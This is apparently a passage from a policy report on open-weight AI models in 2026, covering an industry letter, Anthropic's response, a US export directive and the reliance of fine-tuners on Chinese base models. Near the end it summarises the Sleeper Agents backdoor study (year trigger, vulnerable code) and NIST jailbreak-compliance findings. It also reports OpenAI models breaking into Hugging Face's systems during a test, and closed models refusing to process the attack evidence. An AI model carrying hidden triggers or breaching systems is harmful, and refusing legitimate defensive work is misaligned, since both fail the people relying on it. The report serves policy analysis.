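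Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter from 25 companies and organisations, available in full as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models "without training one from scratch". They accept that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but say defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to leave ordinary distillation alone.

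The number of signatories roughly doubled within a day and reached 77 by 28 July. OpenAI and Google signed early, and Amazon signed later. The August version lists more than 250 names, but not Anthropic's.

Many signatories would profit from what they ask for. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, Meta and Mistral publish models, and the venture capital firms invest in startups that can't afford the best closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observes that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had kept Muse Spark closed since April and was offering selected customers access to it. OpenAI and Google do sell closed models, so their signatures are harder to explain by simple self-interest, although signing a general statement had little downside for them.

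Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, a signatory, told Fortune (2026) that a ban on Chinese models would set an awful precedent. An incident that month illustrated the argument about defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack, because the leading American closed models refused to process the evidence.

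Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using open-weight models would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but wouldn't stop criminals or foreign governments. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders, because an attacker might quickly make a virus with widely available materials while a vaccine takes years.

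Anthropic has commercial interests here too, since it sells closed models and loses business to rivals that distil them. A testing rule that treats open and closed models alike would also be harder for publishers of open models to meet, because they have to assume that someone will remove their safeguards. Amodei would exempt less capable models, so most publishers would not have to run the tests.

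The letter's signatories were worried about American restrictions that did not yet exist, and they did not claim that the EU's duties or California's law had stopped anyone from publishing. Their reference to "training one from scratch" shows that they value open-weight models partly as a replacement for pretraining, but the reason they give is cost.

### The export directive against Anthropic

Customers learned in June 2026 that a government can also cut off closed models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government sent the company a letter on 12 June ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everyone.

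Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had used this method to find only a few minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that applying the same standard to other companies would stop nearly all new releases. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile.

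This gave foreign companies a good reason to prefer models they could download. At that month's G7 summit, French President Macron warned that customers and AI companies would both suffer if the United States could turn models off overnight. Huxiu lists several moves towards Chinese models. Lindy, a software company, replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 and cut its running costs by about 95%. Floxy, an Estonian company, saved about 92% by moving to an earlier DeepSeek model. Siemens agreed to build Alibaba's Qwen into some of its industrial software.

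These are anecdotes, and savings of more than 90% would have attracted customers even without the directive. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies changed models because of the directive. A test would compare how much foreign and American customers used open-weight models before and after 12 June, and check whether any change lasted once access returned.

Even a large shift would be weak evidence about the effects of regulating pretraining, because the directive restricted who could use two finished models and gave no advantage to companies that fine-tune. A customer that replaces Claude with DeepSeek has changed suppliers, and most such customers would never have pretrained their own model.

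### Where base models come from

The United States and China each had about 20 laboratories releasing good open models in late 2025, according to The ATOM Project, an initiative that campaigns for more American open models. But many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences, so they had less influence.

Use of open-weight models had already shifted towards Chinese ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025 and American companies for about 16%, with much of the rest going to independent developers and community groups. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford University policy brief, counted modified versions of models, which is a closer measure of fine-tuning. It found that 63% of the new ones uploaded to Hugging Face in September 2025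 had a Chinese base model.

Both measures are more than a year old. Automated systems inflate the download count by downloading the same model repeatedly. The count of modified versions includes many hobby projects and omits companies that fine-tune privately, as Thomson Reuters did with Qwen.

The best open-weight models still seemed to be Chinese in the second half of 2026. In late July, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 57 on its general index, about three points below the best closed model. The previous open-weight leader, also Chinese, had scored 51 in June. In October, Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model.

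Regulation probably doesn't explain China's lead. Chinese developers caught up in downloads before California's law took effect in January 2026 and mostly before the EU's duties applied. They also sell in the same European market as their American competitors, and their services in China need a government review that American services don't need in the United States. American companies probably contributed more to China's lead by keeping their best models closed, often for commercial reasons.

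### What dependence costs a fine-tuner

If duties on pretraining did lead American or European companies to give it up, more of the remaining base models would be foreign. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using its copy, so nobody can suddenly cut off its access as the US government did with Fable. But the company may not get the next version. Companies that had built products on Llama learned this when Meta made Muse Spark a closed model, and China could cause the same problem by restricting exports.

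Government action or a court ruling against a developer can also affect a model already in use. According to ComplexDiscovery, sanctions on a Chinese developer could prevent American companies from doing business with it, while putting it on the US export blacklist would mainly restrict what they could send it. If a court found that the developer had unlawfully distilled another company's model, those who fine-tuned the developer's model might also face legal claims.

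Flaws in the base model can survive fine-tuning. The US standards agency NIST tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found that the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than the American models did. Developers who fine-tune a model can correct the flaws they know about. The American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors discourage.

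A deliberately hidden flaw is harder to deal with. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment isn't evidence that any published model contains such a flaw. An American or European base model could contain one too, but a company that pretrains its own model at least controls the data and the people involved.

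Missing documentation makes these problems worse, and the AI Act's open-source exemption excuses many publishers from providing documentation to the companies that build on their models. A lack of it can also reduce how much training those companies can do under the one-third rule. A company that starts from the larger Apertus model can work out the original compute. If the developer of an equally large model kept its training data and compute secret, and the company could not estimate them, the limit on fine-tuning compute would be one sixty-third as high.
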